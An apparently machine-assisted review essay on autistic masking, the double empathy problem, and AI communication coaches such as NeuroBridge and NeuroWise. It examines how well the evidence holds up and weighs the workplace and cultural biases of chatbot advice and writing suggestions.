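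Masking can help autistic people make a good impression on neurotypical people, be included and get work, according to studies cited in *Reclaiming selfhood* (Hedlund, Unéus and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study of 111 autistic adults in which those who were more open about being autistic had lower well-being, perhaps because openness exposed them to discrimination. A coach that told every user to stop masking would therefore be reckless.

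### Masking and stress, four hours at a time

Most studies of masking rely on people's memories of how much they masked and how they felt. Scheeren, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking, social context and perceived stress in autistic adults*, asked soon afterward. Over 28 days, 87 autistic adults answered questions on a phone app, usually two to four times a day. They reported whom they had been with in the past four hours, how stressed they had felt, and whether they could "completely be myself".

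The researchers turned the last answer into a masking score from 0 to 100 percent. It averaged 16 percent when participants were alone and 36 percent when they were with others. Only 35 people had spent any of these periods solely with other autistic people. Their scores averaged 20 percent during those periods and 40 percent when non-autistic people were present.

People who masked more were also more stressed, and differences in masking accounted for 32 percent of the variation in stress between participants. Individual participants also reported more stress in periods when they masked more than they usually did, so the link can't come only from anxious people being more inclined to mask.

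The link between masking and stress still doesn't show that masking causes stress. A tense meeting could produce both, and stress could make a person mask more. Masking more than usual in one period didn't predict a person's stress four hours later, once the researchers accounted for how much the person was masking by then. The strain may pass quickly, or something other than masking may cause it.

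The measure is also crude, since someone who hides her sexuality or her dislike of the host can't completely be herself either. The participants had an average age of 48, and most had received their diagnosis as adults. All had joined a trial of a stress-management app, so they may have been unusually stressed. Scheeren and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look for benefits of masking, such as keeping a friendship.

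In an exploratory analysis, the link between a person's usual level of masking and their stress was steepest among participants who reported relatively few autistic traits. Scheeren and colleagues suggest that such people may mask so convincingly that nobody notices what they need. If so, a coach that graded users on how typical they seemed could give its highest scores to some of those under the most stress.

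Most other research also finds that masking and poor mental health go together. Scheeren and colleagues cite a review in which eight of ten studies linked masking to worse mental health, usually anxiety, depression or stress. They also mention newer work suggesting the link is fairly modest for most autistic adults but strong for a subgroup. It is therefore too sweeping to say that masking harms autistic people, but a developer has good reason to look out for harm.

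### What happens when people stop

Hedlund and colleagues interviewed 29 autistic adults in Sweden, 17 of whom also had ADHD, about what makes a good autistic life. All of them talked about unmasking in some form, though it wasn't the topic of the interviews. The researchers describe four steps. A person notices that she needs to mask less, often because she is exhausted. She works out when and how she masks, tries to change, and then deals with other people's reactions. She may repeat these steps in each new setting.

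The second step can take a long time because much masking has become automatic. Participants mentioned eye contact, facial expressions, answering before they had finished thinking, and pretending to understand. A coach that rewarded quick, smooth replies could make the last two habits worse. One participant described constantly analysing her colleagues' energy, tone and choice of words "so that I can give them what they want", which some developers might regard as the skill they were trying to teach.

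People usually began unmasking with small changes in safe places, such as no longer controlling their facial expressions at home, or asking for more time to answer. Many then felt more relaxed, had more energy and were less anxious. One woman told a café worker that she was autistic and didn't like trying new things, and the worker made her the sandwich she wanted. But when others stopped looking cheerful, people kept asking whether they were all right, and some found that people took their curiosity as a challenge. One participant had never been so exhausted as in the year after realizing she was autistic, and thought the effects of a lifetime of masking had to wear off.

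These accounts show what unmasking can involve, but not how often it goes well. Most participants were women, and they volunteered through social media. People who had lost a job because they unmasked might be less keen to discuss flourishing. Hedlund and colleagues would still let people use masking as a tool, for instance to get a job. They want social-skills support to focus on explaining norms, communicating needs and speaking up for oneself.

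### What autistic young adults say about the classes

Walsh and colleagues held focus groups with 18 autistic people aged 18 to 30. Only five, all men, had attended a social-skills programme, so the other 13 could comment only on the idea of one.

Kai was grateful for his training. "It really helped a lot," he said, and he thought that without it he would have found some things overwhelming or frustrating. Brook called the approach "generic copy and paste" and said he could predict what the teachers would say next. He didn't object to learning social skills, but he thought spending time on parts he didn't need help with was pointless and would only make a person paranoid. Ethan also worried about self-doubt, and suggested letting people choose modules, like college courses. Sarah, who was diagnosed as an adult, said, "I'm good the way I am."

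An AI coach could address Brook's complaint more easily than a weekly class can, because software can skip what a user already knows. It could also make the problem worse by finding a fault in every message he writes.

### The thinner evidence on ADHD

The participants with ADHD in Hedlund and colleagues' study were all also autistic, so their accounts don't show what masking is like for people who have ADHD alone. In *The lived experience of rejection sensitivity in ADHD*, Rowney-Smith, Sutton and colleagues (2026) spoke to five students with ADHD who felt intense distress at criticism or rejection, or even at the prospect of it. The students mainly masked their hurt. They put on "a mask of toughness", so other people concluded that criticism didn't bother them, and more criticism followed. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a user who shrugs off a coach's corrections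 may be hurt by them.

*Psychoeducation Intervention Effectiveness to Improve Social Skills in Young People with ADHD* pools trials of programmes that teach young people with ADHD, their parents or both about the condition and how to manage it. Social skills improved by 0.39 standard deviations in parents' ratings and 0.32 in teachers'. The gains are small, but here at least teachers saw them too. The programmes did not necessarily teach neurotypical manners, so the result is only weak evidence about whether such lessons would work.

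### Why the gains and costs can't simply be subtracted

The improvements from PEERS are hard to compare with the stress of masking because the studies looked at different people in different circumstances. The PEERS trials mostly followed motivated teenagers for a few months, usually with their parents' help, while Scheeren and colleagues studied adults, most of whom had grown up without a diagnosis. A middle-aged woman who taught herself to pass has had a very different experience from a boy who learns in a friendly group how to invite someone over.

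The two kinds of study can also score the same change in opposite directions. Several PEERS trials used the Social Responsiveness Scale, the questionnaire whose items on tone of voice Ne'eman criticized, which includes a subscale for "autistic mannerisms". If a teenager stops rocking in company, his score improves, whether he has lost the urge to rock or is suppressing it with great effort. In a masking study, the suppression would count as a harm. A developer who reports a better score on this scale should therefore say which items changed.

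Critics of social-skills training should acknowledge that the trials show no sign of short-term harm. Fatta and colleagues measured anxiety and depression, and neither changed more in the course group than in the waiting-list group. Van Pelt and colleagues summarize an earlier PEERS trial in which social anxiety fell. But the Italian trial, the Dutch trial and the trial by Płatos and colleagues did not measure masking, and a few months may be too short for its effects to appear.

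The masking studies also don't show what training does, because they didn't assign anyone to mask. Sarah, a participant in Walsh and colleagues' focus groups, had made her own rule that she would speak if nobody else had for three seconds. She found such strategies stressful and exhausting. A coach could teach the same rule. With practice, she might find it easier to follow and even stop counting. Or she might count in more conversations than before, because the software had presented the rule as correct. To find out which happens, a trial would have to measure how often people mask and how tiring they find it, before and after the lessons.

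## Deciding which side of a conversation to coach

Sarah's three-second rule leaves all the work of joining a conversation to her. A coach could teach her conversation partners to pause now and then, or to ask what she thinks. Whether it should do so depends partly on why conversations between autistic and non-autistic people go wrong. One influential explanation is that each side misunderstands the other.

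### The double empathy problem

*On the ontological status of autism* (Milton, 2012) argues against the view that autistic people lack a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel. Milton places the failure in the interaction between two people with different outlooks, who each try to understand the other and can both get it wrong. He calls this the double empathy problem. He says neurotypical people seldom experience such misunderstanding, while autistic people routinely do. He describes neurotypical people's guesses about autistic people as "often wildly inaccurate" and says autistic people often find them invasive. He suggests that many autistic people have come to understand neurotypical society better than neurotypical people understand them, because they needed to.

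His paper is a short theoretical essay, but it implies a prediction. If the trouble comes from a mismatch, two autistic people should understand each other about as well as two non-autistic people do, and mixed pairs should do worse than either. If it comes from a deficit in autistic people, two autistic people should do worst.

### Passing a story down a line

*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) tested the prediction with a diffusion chain, a controlled version of the game of telephone. A researcher read a story to the first person, who retold it from memory to a second, who retold it to a third, and so on down the line, with only the teller and the listener in the room each time. The story followed a bear on a surreal adventure, so that people couldn't easily guess the parts they had forgotten. The researchers counted how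 many of its 30 details each person passed on.

The study put 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. People passed on an average of 13.0 details in the autistic chains, 12.4 in the non-autistic chains, and 8.9 in the mixed chains. People in the mixed chains also reported less rapport than those in the non-autistic chains.

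That fits Milton's thesis, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Crompton and colleagues write that details disappeared faster in the mixed chains, but in their regression those chains started lower and then lost fewer details at each retelling, about 1.6 compared with 2.2 in the non-autistic chains. The first speakers in two of the three mixed chains passed on only 15 details, while every first speaker in the other chains passed on at least 18. A poor start limits what everyone later in the chain can pass on. These two speakers were non-autistic people talking to autistic listeners, and the researchers suggest that they may have been anxious or have simplified the story. They may also just have had poor memories. The mixed chains still did worse when the researchers rescored everybody relative to the first person in their chain, but three chains of each kind is very few.

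### The larger study

In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment as a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data. They tested 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in 54 chains of up to six. Half the mixed chains began with an autistic person. Each chain passed on a new surreal story and a factual passage about an obscure scientific subject.

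The larger study did not reproduce the loss in mixed chains. The three kinds of chain did not differ significantly on either passage. For the story, the data were about 8 times as likely under a statistical model that ignored the kind of chain as under one that included it. For the factual passage, they were 125 times as likely. This is evidence that the kind of chain made no difference, rather than just a failure to detect one. As in 2020, autistic chains did about as well as non-autistic ones overall. However, they lost details of the surreal story slightly faster, which nobody had predicted.

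Rapport did differ between the chains. Participants rated each exchange on five scales, for a maximum of 500 points. Speakers in non-autistic chains gave ratings about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. *Communication between autistic and non-autistic people* (2024), a briefing from the group's own Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre, says that autistic and non-autistic people each had higher rapport among themselves. The paper's main figures give little support to the claim about autistic people, because ratings in the autistic and mixed chains differed by less than three points.

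The researchers told two-thirds of the participants which kind of chain they were in. Listeners who knew this rated rapport about 20 points higher than those who didn't. The benefit for speakers was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance. Knowing had a negligible effect on how much information got through. The participants were strangers with no power over one another, so this small benefit is a poor reason for a coach to tell a user to disclose at work.

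The University of Edinburgh's press summary, *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate*, reports that the three kinds of group did equally well but presents the findings as confirmation of the smaller study. They confirm only that autistic people share information well with each other. The larger study did not reproduce the loss of information in mixed chains, which was the more direct evidence for a mismatch. The Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre briefing plainly acknowledges this difference between the studies.

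Crompton and colleagues think the new participants may have varied so much in age, gender and ethnicity that these differences hid the effect of neurotype. If so, neurotype may also matter less in an ordinary office, where people vary too. The autistic participants, who were younger than those in 2020, may also have masked more, which would have helped them get the details across but been hard on them. Nobody measured masking, so this is a guess. Retelling a passage is also mostly one-way, with few of the hints and chances to take offence that come up in a workplace conversation.

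### Puzzles, feelings and sushi

In another experiment, people showed one another how to fold a puzzle toy of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025, *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment within and between autistic and non-autistic*). Mixed chains again did no worse than the others. Wilks and colleagues suggest that a mismatch may matter less when the task needs less language. Their 310 participants appear to be the same volunteers as in the story experiment, since the two groups match almost exactly in number, age and location, so the result shouldn't count as an independent replication.

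In *Diagnostic status influences rapport and communicative behaviours in dyadic interactions*, Efthimiou, Lewis and colleagues (2025) had 54 pairs of strangers talk freely for five minutes. Autistic participants reported lower rapport whether or not their partner was autistic, although knowing their partner's status made some difference. A pure mismatch theory would predict higher rapport between two autistic people.

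Understanding feelings is closer to what most people mean by empathy. In the preprint *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic people watched videos of people telling stories from their own lives. They rated moment by moment how the storyteller felt, and the researchers compared these ratings with the storyteller's own. Autistic viewers had a slight relative advantage with autistic storytellers, but it fell just short of significance. Neither group was more accurate overall, yet non-autistic viewers rated their own empathy considerably higher than autistic viewers rated theirs. A coach for non-autistic people therefore can't take their confidence as a sign of skill.

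Shannon Cahalan and her colleagues studied the simpler question of how people learn what someone else likes. Dolan (2026), in *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism*, reports that participants guessed how much a teenager liked things like sushi or roller skates, and saw the real answer after each guess. Non-autistic adults guessed better about non-autistic teenagers than about autistic ones. Autistic teenagers did too, although the researchers had expected them to do better with their own group. The likely reason is that autistic teenagers' tastes varied more, so knowing what was typical of the group helped less.

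The researchers' preprint, *Rethinking the double empathy problem*, describes this result as "contradicting" the thesis for social learning. When the study came out in a journal, a George Washington University press release, *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026), called it new evidence for the thesis. The preprint's reading is better, because the thesis implies that autistic teenagers should have had the advantage with autistic peers. However, guessing a person's preferences, such as whether she likes sushi, is very different from understanding what she means.

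### What a developer can still rely on

Some psychologists think the thesis isn't ready for practical use. *The double empathy problem* (Livingston and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have defined it poorly, confuse it with other ideas and struggle to derive clear predictions from it. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that this is a double standard, because the rival idea that autistic people lack empathy is no better defined. A review of autism research found 31 conceptions of empathy. The paper also defends the thesis against studies in which autistic people misunderstood each other, arguing that autistic people grow up learning non-autistic norms and may mask even with each other.

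The complaint about double standards is fair, but the defence based on masking is riskier. If masking can explain both why mixed pairs succeed and why autistic pairs fail, hardly any result could count against the thesis. Researchers would have to measure masking before using it as an explanation.

Even so, the evidence doesn't support the claim that autistic speakers are bad at passing on information, at least for people like those in the chains, who all spoke and mostly had above-average IQs. It also doesn't firmly establish that mixing neurotypes always harms communication. So a coach shouldn't tell an autistic user that she explains things badly because she is autistic, or tell her colleague that the two of them are bound to misunderstand each other.

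There are reasons to coach the non-autistic person even if mixed conversations don't fail more often than others. One person may be doing most of the adapting even when all the information gets through. The non-autistic person also has something to learn. Crompton and colleagues cite studies in which non-autistic people misread autistic people's facial expressions and intentions, and said they had been helpful when their behaviour showed no sign of it.

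Suppose a manager writes, "Could you look at this when you get a chance?" and means by Thursday. A coach can teach the employee to ask about deadlines, but she will have to keep asking. If the coach teaches the manager to put the date in the message, everyone he writes to will benefit. It makes sense to start with the person whose change takes less effort and helps more people, in this case the manager. If the user is dealing with customers she will meet only once, coaching her may be the only option.

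Sometimes neither person needs coaching, and moving the conversation to a quiet room may help more. In *Navigating Mixed-Neurotype Dialogue*, Miller, Conner and colleagues (2026) surveyed autistic adults, who said that loud or unpredictable places often made them lose words or withdraw from the conversation.

The evidence is less clear on which habits a coach should teach the non-autistic person. The review *Communication in Autistic Adults* cites evidence that eye contact and signals such as "uh-huh" are associated with higher rapport between non-autistic people but lower rapport between autistic people. However, when Efthimiou and colleagues measured nods, smiles, laughter and "uh-huh"s, these behaviours didn't explain the differences in rapport, so teaching clear wording is safer than teaching nodding.

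### NeuroBridge

*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) describes a coach built at Tufts University for neurotypical people. The user enters a name, pronouns and a topic she enjoys. A language model then creates a character who shares her interest, writes directly and takes words literally.

The user writes a message to the character, the system turns it into three versions, and she picks one to send. In one example, she wants to know how to make a piece of software run faster. The version "Is there a way to speed it up?" could be read as a yes-or-no question, while "What methods can be used?" clearly asks for methods. If she sends the ambiguous version, the character asks which she meant, and a feedback panel explains both readings, identifies the better version and supplies a follow-up message. If she picks the clear version, the panel explains why it worked. Other exercises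 cover figures of speech, emojis with several meanings, and a remark from the character that might seem blunt, where the user must choose between taking offence and accepting the character's style.

Three autistic students tried the tool at three stages of its development. They suggested that the character ask "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing, because that was how they usually dealt with uncertainty.

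Twelve neurotypical people from a university then used NeuroBridge in sessions of about 90 minutes. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 5.8 for the statement that it helped them recognise differences in communication style, and 5.6 for the statement that it would influence how they talked to autistic people. Most also chose better messages when a similar situation came up again. But the study had no comparison group or prior survey, and its results rest mainly on what participants said straight afterwards. Participants also tended to agree, with an average rating of 5.3, that social-skills training can benefit autistic people. Using the tool hadn't convinced them that adapting was solely their job, though it is debatable whether it should have.

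In some exercises, the model inserted crystal-ball and alien emojis that baffled participants, or wrote "blunt" remarks, several of which they found reasonable. Participants mostly liked the feedback, but some became defensive during the exercise on bluntness. One said that parts of the feedback felt like "almost an attack on how you talk", and another felt that it took away his agency. Autistic people have made much the same complaints about social-skills training. NeuroBridge also marks one message as best, so it keeps the assumption that a situation has a single right answer. ASAN objects to that assumption when the learner is autistic.

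### NeuroWise

*NeuroWise* focuses on distress more than wording. The user plays someone who comes home with strong-smelling Thai food on a Friday, when her autistic partner Alex was expecting the usual pizza. The user types messages to Alex, who is played by a language model. The model also classifies each message, for example as validating Alex's feelings, applying pressure or offering options. Fixed rules then adjust a bar showing Alex's stress on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. If the stress rises sharply, an "Interpreter" explains what Alex may be experiencing and a "Coach" suggests what to say next.

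The researchers randomly assigned 30 neurotypical adults to this version or to the same conversation with Alex without the bar, explanations or suggestions. Participants rated their agreement with two statements before and after. One was that conversations would mostly stop going wrong if autistic people adopted the usual social rules. Agreement with this statement fell by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale in the group with the full system and rose by 0.30 in the other group, a statistically significant difference. This result suggests that developers should be careful about role-play that lacks explanations, because an upsetting conversation with a simulated autistic person might leave users more inclined to blame autistic people.

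Users of the full system also finished in a median of 8 turns instead of 11, which the researchers call more efficient. But Alex's final stress was about the same in both groups, and a shorter conversation isn't necessarily kinder. One user noticed that the bar went down when he followed the Coach's suggestions, so some people may just have learned how to lower it.

The bar's usefulness depends on how accurately it estimates what distresses Alex. Its scores agreed well with two human raters' scores, but the researchers leave involving autistic collaborators to future work. Until autistic people have checked the Interpreter, it could be teaching users the same inaccurate guesses that Milton complained about, and making users more confident in them.

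### Does a simulated autistic partner create a stereotype?

One NeuroBridge participant concluded that the autistic character's reading comprehension was "a bit below average". Others doubted that a thumbs-up or fire emoji would confuse an autistic person, although the autistic advisers had warned that simple-looking expressions can be confusing in some contexts. Most participants thought the portrayal was accurate, but those who knew little about autism had no way to judge. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that users may readily accept a false portrayal.

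More realistic dialogue won't fix this, because one character would still stand for a whole group. The study of preferences is relevant because, if autistic people's tastes vary more than other people's, a user who has learned one autistic "profile" may be more confident about the next autistic person she meets without being any more accurate. Participants suggested adding several characters and links to autistic people's own accounts, and both would help.

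A coach could also leave out the diagnosis. The NeuroBridge developers left it out of their instructions to the model to avoid triggering its biases about autism, but they still told users to choose a message based on their "understanding of autistic communication styles". They could have introduced Julia, one of the characters, as a colleague who takes words literally. Users would get the same practice in clear wording without learning that all autistic people are like Julia. But someone who wants to understand an autistic relative would learn less about autism. For that user, a coach could concentrate on questions to ask the relative, such as whether he would rather have advice in writing, and leave the answers to him.

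### Who would use such a coach?

Milton writes that neurotypical people have no pressing personal need to understand an autistic person unless they are close to one, so there is reason to expect little demand for coaching from them. An autistic employee who fears losing her job has a strong reason to buy a coach, while her colleagues have almost none. If developers build only what individual users will pay for, they will mostly build coaches for autistic people.

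Relatives of autistic people may seek out coaching even if most non-autistic people don't. One NeuroBridge participant, who has an autistic sister, said it would have helped him a lot when he was growing up. Organisations can also pay for training their staff wouldn't buy themselves. Haroon and colleagues propose exercises for teachers and doctors, whose misunderstandings can do more damage because they have authority over the other person. An employer could start with managers for the same reason. If it trains all of them to give clear instructions, employees can benefit without disclosing a diagnosis. However, some of the researchers' volunteers were defensive, and compulsory training may meet more resistance.

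Human teachers are an alternative to software, and the Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre suggests that workplaces offer non-autistic staff training led by autistic people. These trainers can answer questions from experience and disagree with one another in front of the class, which makes staff less likely to assume that any one of them is typical. A simulation is available at any hour and lets people make mistakes without hurting anyone, so an employer might reasonably use it for practice after a class. Before paying for it, though, the employer should ask whether autistic colleagues notice any difference in the staff who use it, which neither the NeuroBridge nor the NeuroWise study measured.

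## Choosing norms for workplaces, cultures and dialects

Good advice about conversation at work has to fit the particular workplace. A general chatbot has no information about that workplace unless the user describes it, but people ask it for advice anyway.

### Eleven workers and one job coach

In an early study of such advice, *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic workers asked two chatbots their own questions about work. One, Paprika, ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The other, Pepper, was really a graduate student typing the answers. Each participant had four conversations of up to ten minutes, two with each, and rated them on seven-point scales.

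Nine of the 11 participants preferred Paprika, which had an average helpfulness rating of 5.75, compared with 4.2 for Pepper. After the first six participants, the researchers slowed Paprika down and kept its answers about as long as Pepper's, but the gap in helpfulness widened. Much of the praise was not about the advice itself. Nine participants liked the clear layout of numbered or bulleted lists, and six liked the privacy. Five said they had no one they could rely on for help with communication at work.

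The researchers then showed the transcripts to a counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students. She said much of Paprika's advice matched her own, and she praised its suggestion to keep written records of a conflict with a supervisor. But she found some of the advice misleading and rooted in neurotypical assumptions. She was satisfied with the student's answers.

The researchers asked Paprika again one participant's question about how to form connections at a conference, and it gave ten tips. The first was to be approachable by smiling and keeping "open body language", and the last was "be yourself". The counsellor had objected to similar advice in the transcripts. She said that in neurotypical culture, being approachable means things like making eye contact and laughing at people's jokes. Eye contact isn't easy for autistic people, and even knowing what "approachable"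 means can be hard. She also objected when Paprika told people to embrace their unique qualities, because many autistic people have found that being themselves causes problems.

Both complaints concern what happens after the user closes the chat, though they sound like opposites. The counsellor wanted to know whether the person could carry out the advice and what she would do if it went badly. The participants valued a clear, private explanation from something that wouldn't judge them for asking. One called it "neurotypical worldbuilding".

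Jang and colleagues see this as a choice about whose idea of good advice developers should put first. Developers do face that choice when the advice involves masking. But the two sides seem closer on the conference question, since no participant asked for vague advice. A coach could keep the list, replace "be approachable" with "ask a speaker one question about the talk", and add what to do if the speaker hurries off.

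When the researchers told Paprika that the user was autistic, it stopped recommending smiling and suggested smaller sessions, regular breaks and being open about autism. The researchers call the last suggestion "highly questionable" because disclosing autism at work can be risky. The study relied on one counsellor, one student and a model that is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about the quality of current chatbots. But it gives developers a reason not to treat users' satisfaction as proof that the advice is good.

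### Rewriting a message

Many people also ask chatbots to rewrite what they have written. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 Reddit, X and Tumblr posts about ChatGPT from January 2023 to September 2025, all by people who identified themselves as autistic.

One user wanted to tell a colleague that three messages in a week had produced only a vague "later" while the people waiting were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note without the accusation. It said that the user's part of the system was working and still told the colleague that they needed to take the lead on a fix. Many non-autistic people would make the same edit, and ChatGPT saved this user the effort of translating anger into office language.

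Another user got such good results that they began running every email through ChatGPT. They felt that algorithms were dealing with people through them, and said it "felt like the ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues did not measure how often rewriting helps people cope and how often it leaves them feeling this way.

The two cases may differ in whether the user still decides what to say. A rewriting tool could show each change with a reason, such as "I cut 'all you did was' because it blames him". The user could then reject the change, or learn from it and need the tool less. The tool could also let her exempt messages to colleagues who like her plain style. If it only returns a finished message, it treats every draft as faulty.

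Autistic people can also be suspected of using AI when they write without any help. Jang and colleagues quote a social media exchange in which someone complained that an email was clearly AI-written and lacked warmth. The sender answered, "It's not an AI. I'm just Autistic." One user in Ma and colleagues' study ran messages through ChatGPT to sound less like an AI.

### When the employer buys the coach

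Jang and colleagues told participants that the chatbots had no connection to workplace software and would not report to an employer. An employer who buys a coach may not be able to promise that, so employees might trust the coach less than the participants trusted Paprika.

An employer and an employee often want the same thing, such as instructions the employee understands. Their interests diverge when she asks how to refuse overtime, request an adjustment or document a dispute with her manager. Although Paprika had no employer behind it, it told a veterinary assistant facing a confrontation to keep the patient's "well-being and satisfaction" as her top priority. The counsellor worried that this would push the assistant to overexert herself. A company could build the same bias into a coach on purpose, or by accident if nobody in the purchasing department thought to include advice about keeping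 records.

An employer might also buy a coach instead of fixing the workplace. All 11 participants had struggled to get clear enough instructions, and one said that asking for specifics made her look as if she needed "hand-holding". A coach can teach her to ask more smoothly, but the instructions will still be vague. Jang and colleagues also worry that supervisors may come to require such tools for autistic workers in low-resource occupations.

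Before signing a contract, the buyer should make sure that managers can't read conversations or scores, that employees can decline to use the coach, and that the coach tells them who paid for it and who wrote its rules. A reviewer can also test the coach with a question on which the employer's and employee's interests differ, such as "My manager refused to give me written instructions. What can I do?" If the employer's version leaves out options that the same model gives a private user, the employer's settings are the likely reason.

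### Requirement, custom or taste

An employer has a legitimate say over some behaviour. A veterinary assistant must tell an animal's owner how much medicine to give and check that he has understood. That is a job requirement, because the animal may suffer if she doesn't. The staff may also have a local custom of chatting about the pet first, which most people there follow and expect, but the treatment doesn't depend on it. The head vet may also dislike emails without a greeting, which is a personal taste.

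A coach can label each correction and name its source. It might tell the assistant, "Custom: you said most of your colleagues chat first." If the coach has no source, it should say that it is guessing. A custom is a requirement only if someone can say what goes wrong without it, even if the employer has written "maintains a positive demeanour" into the job description.

The label also doesn't show how much the user risks by ignoring a norm. She could get into more trouble for ignoring the head vet's taste than for ignoring a custom, so the coach should describe the likely consequences separately.

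Some professions have written standards for conversation that a developer can use. The standard for CARE, a counselling coach built on Stanford's AI Partner/AI Mentor design, came from therapist supervisors. According to Stanford HAI, their framework included motivational interviewing, in which counsellors draw out a client's own reasons to change. After training on the supervisors' critiques, the model generated several alternative responses, picked the most effective and trained further on the highest-scoring ones.

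This last step probably makes the mentor more consistent, but it could also reinforce any bias in the standard. That is acceptable for trainee therapists, who have chosen a profession whose supervisors will judge them in much the same way, but office workers have made no such choice. A company that wanted a similar coach for its sales staff would first have to decide who its experts were, because its managers, top salespeople and customers might all criticise the same conversation differently.

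The Stanford team doesn't expect its standard to suit everyone without changes. It is starting a collaboration in India that will require adapting both the simulated partners and the mentor to another language and culture.

### What translators changed in PEERS

PEERS, an American friendship course for autistic teenagers, bases its rules on what typically developing teenagers do. When researchers took it abroad, they had to find out what teenagers did there.

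*Examining the Treatment Efficacy of PEERS in Japan* (Yamada, Miura and colleagues, 2019) describes the Japanese version of the course, which the researchers tried on two adolescents and their parents. They also surveyed 258 middle-school students in Osaka. The American course suggests shrugging or eye-rolling in response to teasing. Japanese teenagers rarely do either, so the researchers kept only short spoken replies such as "So what?" They also shortened the tour that a host gives guests from the whole home to the living room and bathroom. They dropped a round of a game in which teenagers practised eye contact by noting one another's eye colour, because most Japanese people's eyes are a similar colour, not because eye contact might be uncomfortable.

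Japanese teenagers also had less time for get-togethers, because many spend their afternoons in school clubs or cram schools and see friends briefly on the way home. Yamada and colleagues suggest rethinking how much the course emphasizes regular get-togethers. When testing the course, PEERS researchers count get-togethers as a sign of friendship, but a Japanese teenager with good friends might report very few. Yamada's team added a question about meetings outside the home, which would catch some of what the American questionnaire missed.

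The researchers didn't always follow local practice. Japanese adolescents don't usually ask guests what they would like to eat or drink, but the researchers kept that step as a formal welcome. A boy who does this may seem oddly stiff to his friends.

In Poland, the manual's age was a bigger reason to revise it than cultural differences were. *Effects of Social Skills Training for Adolescents on the Autism Spectrum* explains that earlier translations had needed only minor cultural changes, but social media and online gaming had since transformed how teenagers kept up friendships, so the Polish team added newer material. The team also dropped a system of reward tokens that participants found competitive and stressful, and called the program a "workshop" because some autistic self-advocates disliked the word "training". Both of these changes responded to the views of autistic people rather than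 to Polish manners.

Fatta and colleagues surveyed 185 non-autistic students at one high school in Rome. They included a social group in their course if at least 40 percent of the students selected it, and an activity if at least 15 percent mentioned it. Few developers define "what people do" so exactly, but the cut-offs are arbitrary. A group that a third of the students selected would be left out, even if it would suit a particular autistic teenager best. The Japanese team was more generous and added card games, shogi (Japanese chess) and cosplay to its list of places to find friends. Fatta and colleagues write that non-autistic teenagers should be encouraged to understand autistic people's social cues and needs, although their course enrolled only autistic teenagers.

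### The country a model assumes

If a developer translates an app without choosing norms for its users, the language model will fill them in. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that models typically assume a Western or even American setting when a prompt is in English and names no country. A coach should therefore at least ask where the user works.

Naming the country doesn't guarantee a good answer, however. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) gave models a situation, the relationship between the speakers, their culture and the first turn of a conversation. The model chose among five replies, and its choice counted as correct if it fell within the range that people in that culture accept. GPT-5-mini scored 73 percent for the Netherlands but only 44 percent for India. GPT-4.1 scored 71 percent for America and 48 percent for Korea.

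The paper concludes that models do best in Western cultures, which is true on average, but GPT-4.1 did better on Japan and Nigeria than on the Netherlands. For a developer, it matters more that these models, all from 2025, often chose badly even for their best countries.

A model can also learn a rule without learning where it stops applying. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports the main finding given in its title. A coach with that fault would present a local habit as common sense. *ScopeBench* (2026) can be used to test for this, since it contains 2,348 norms specific to one of 49 countries and 975 that it labels universal. A workplace coach with a perfect score would still have plenty to learn, because two offices in the same city can have different customs.

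### Suggestions that change how people write

A writing tool can change a person's style without correcting them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as they typed. When Indians wrote about a favourite festival, the first festival the model suggested was always Christmas.

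The suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same. One of the four pieces was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A simple computer program could tell from the email whether the writer was Indian or American 83 percent of the time without suggestions, but only 60 percent of the time with them. Those two percentages are rough, because they are based on just 53 emails written without suggestions and 65 written with them.

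Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style more than Americans moved towards the Indians', though both shifts were small. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the Indians' larger shift, because the suggestions didn't significantly reduce errors in their texts. The participants hadn't asked for this change. An Indian employee writing to an American client might welcome it, but one writing to an Indian boss might not.

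In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues tested complete drafts from newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). In their own language, 86 Japanese and 89 American workers each wrote three emails to a boss: one unaided, one with a direct draft to edit and one with an indirect draft to edit. The researchers then counted signs of indirectness and deference, such as hedges, apologies and polite forms of request.

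Japanese participants used more of these when they wrote unaided. With the direct draft, they used 3.7 fewer per 100 words than before. Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect draft. Drafts in the style typical of the participant's country changed the count by about 0.2 for the Japanese and 0.5 for the Americans.

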